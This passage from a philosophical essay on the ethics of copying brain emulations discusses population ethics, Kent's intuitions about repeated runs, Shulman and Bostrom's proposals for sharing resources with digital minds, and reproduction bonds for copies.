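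Suppose 50,000 of the million have lives at −10 and the rest stay at +1. The total falls to 450,000, which is still higher than the thousand's. If 90,000 are at −10, the total is only 10,000, which is lower than the thousand's. The thousand have the higher total once more than about 8.3% of the million are at −10. When most lives are barely good, the answer depends on a small minority and on exactly where the zero point lies, and nobody can measure either well. Both versions of the million would be unacceptable on the asymmetric view, because the good lives can't make up for the bad ones.

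Mogensen examines an argument for a more extreme conclusion, that no number of good lives, however wonderful, can make up for even one life of terrible torture. The first premise is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Given some standard assumptions about ranking populations, a single tortured life is then also worse than any number of those mildly bad lives. The second premise is that enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, so a single tortured life must outweigh them too.

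This would condemn almost any large population of emulations, since a thief or a sadist would probably get hold of at least one of the billions of files in circulation. But it would condemn the human population for the same reason. Mogensen doesn't endorse the argument, and thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. One could deny the second premise by holding that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living, but near-subsistence lives are unlikely to be that good. A defender of Hanson would do better to reject the first premise and accept that enough mild misery can be worse than torture, though that is also hard to believe.

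### More copies or better lives?

A million copies of one worker may not be worth as much as a million different people. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that Alice, Bob and others are 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We can scan them and let them live on in sealed computers that never affect the outside world. We could run N different people once each, or run Alice's life N times, identical in every detail. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV. But running Alice N times is cheaper because it needs only one scan, so if we simply add up value, we should choose it.

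Kent, a physicist, finds this hard to accept and describes two intuitions against it. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, perhaps because each extra run adds less than the one before. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that runs after the first add nothing. Kent says he might be happy to hear he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but his gratitude would be "at best muted" if someone promised to repeat the same year in other computers. He argues that whatever is true of identical lives must be very nearly true of lives that differ only by a few glitches.

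Kent compares copies with different people, but his two intuitions also affect the choice between more copies and better lives. Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on good lives. A scan costs $9,000. A plain year as an emulation costs $1,000 and is worth +1, and a richer year costs $2,000 and is worth +1.5.

| What the money buys | Every run counts fully | Each run counts 1% less than the one before | Only the first run counts |
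|---|---|---|---|
| 991 runs of Alice's plain year | 991 | 100 | 1 |
| 495 runs of Alice's richer year | 743 | 149 | 1.5 |
| A plain year for 100 different people | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If every run counts fully, the donor should buy as many plain years as possible. If later runs count slightly less, the donor should buy richer years. If repeat runs have no value, the donor should buy runs of different people.

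Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. This is compatible with Kent's intuitions, because someone can accept that there is more experience and still deny that repeating it has any value. But if repeats add nothing, an owner who tortures a copy, restores it from the same file and repeats exactly the same torture a thousand times does no more harm than by torturing it once. That is hard to believe. The five-hundredth Alice also values her life as much as the first did.

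Kent suggests that the idea might avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if lives barely worth living are so drab that they are all much alike. Copies with long careers would probably differ too much for this to work, since they would have different colleagues and spend decades on different problems. The idea applies much better to copies that start from the same file every morning and do the same hour's work. Kent also warns that such arguments can become coded attempts to dehumanise people, and an owner who wanted to delete a thousand copies would have a motive to call them repeats.

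### What very large numbers could claim

Even if the original, the copy and the employer all agree, copying can affect everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country pays $10,000 a year to each of a million humans, that an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run, and that some emulations then make 99 million copies. If the budget stays the same and is split equally, each person gets $100, which is too little for a human to live on and a tenth of what an emulation needs. Dividing the money according to need wouldn't save the humans either. The $10,000 that supports one human for a year would run ten emulations, so a government that wanted to support as many lives as possible would give all the money to the emulations.

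David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, thinks Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates two ideas. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own wellbeing, but they also cite fast copying as a way for such beings to arise. A million copies may together outweigh a human even if no single copy has a stronger claim than the human does. This is probably the right way to think about emulations. Each has an ordinary human claim that takes few resources to meet, and there could be an enormous number of them.

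Humans could try to protect themselves by saying that digital minds count for less. Shulman and Bostrom accept that we may owe different things to minds very unlike ours, but they say emulations are too similar to us for this to apply. They prefer a compromise in which 99.99% of resources go to the digital minds that benefit most from them and 0.01% go to humans. A supporter of the total view would get almost everything they wanted. Humans might also get 90% or more of what they wanted, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. It would be hard to make this compromise last once humans were a tiny minority.

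The number of copies could grow quickly. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents disagreed about whether that welfare would be good or bad overall. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, but people could copy emulations just as fast.

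Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Parents might have to get a permit under a quota, or post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. People who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with their duplicates. Applying the same rules to emulations would therefore not discriminate against them.

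A bond would work well for copies meant to last. The $20,000 that would support a revived person indefinitely in the earlier example would also support a copy that lost its job. But if the creator of a one-hour copy gets the bond back when the copy ends, the creator would have an incentive to delete it. If the money has to stay with the copy instead, nobody will pay $20,000 for an hour's work that sells for 13 cents, and most of the short-lived copies Hanson expects would never exist.
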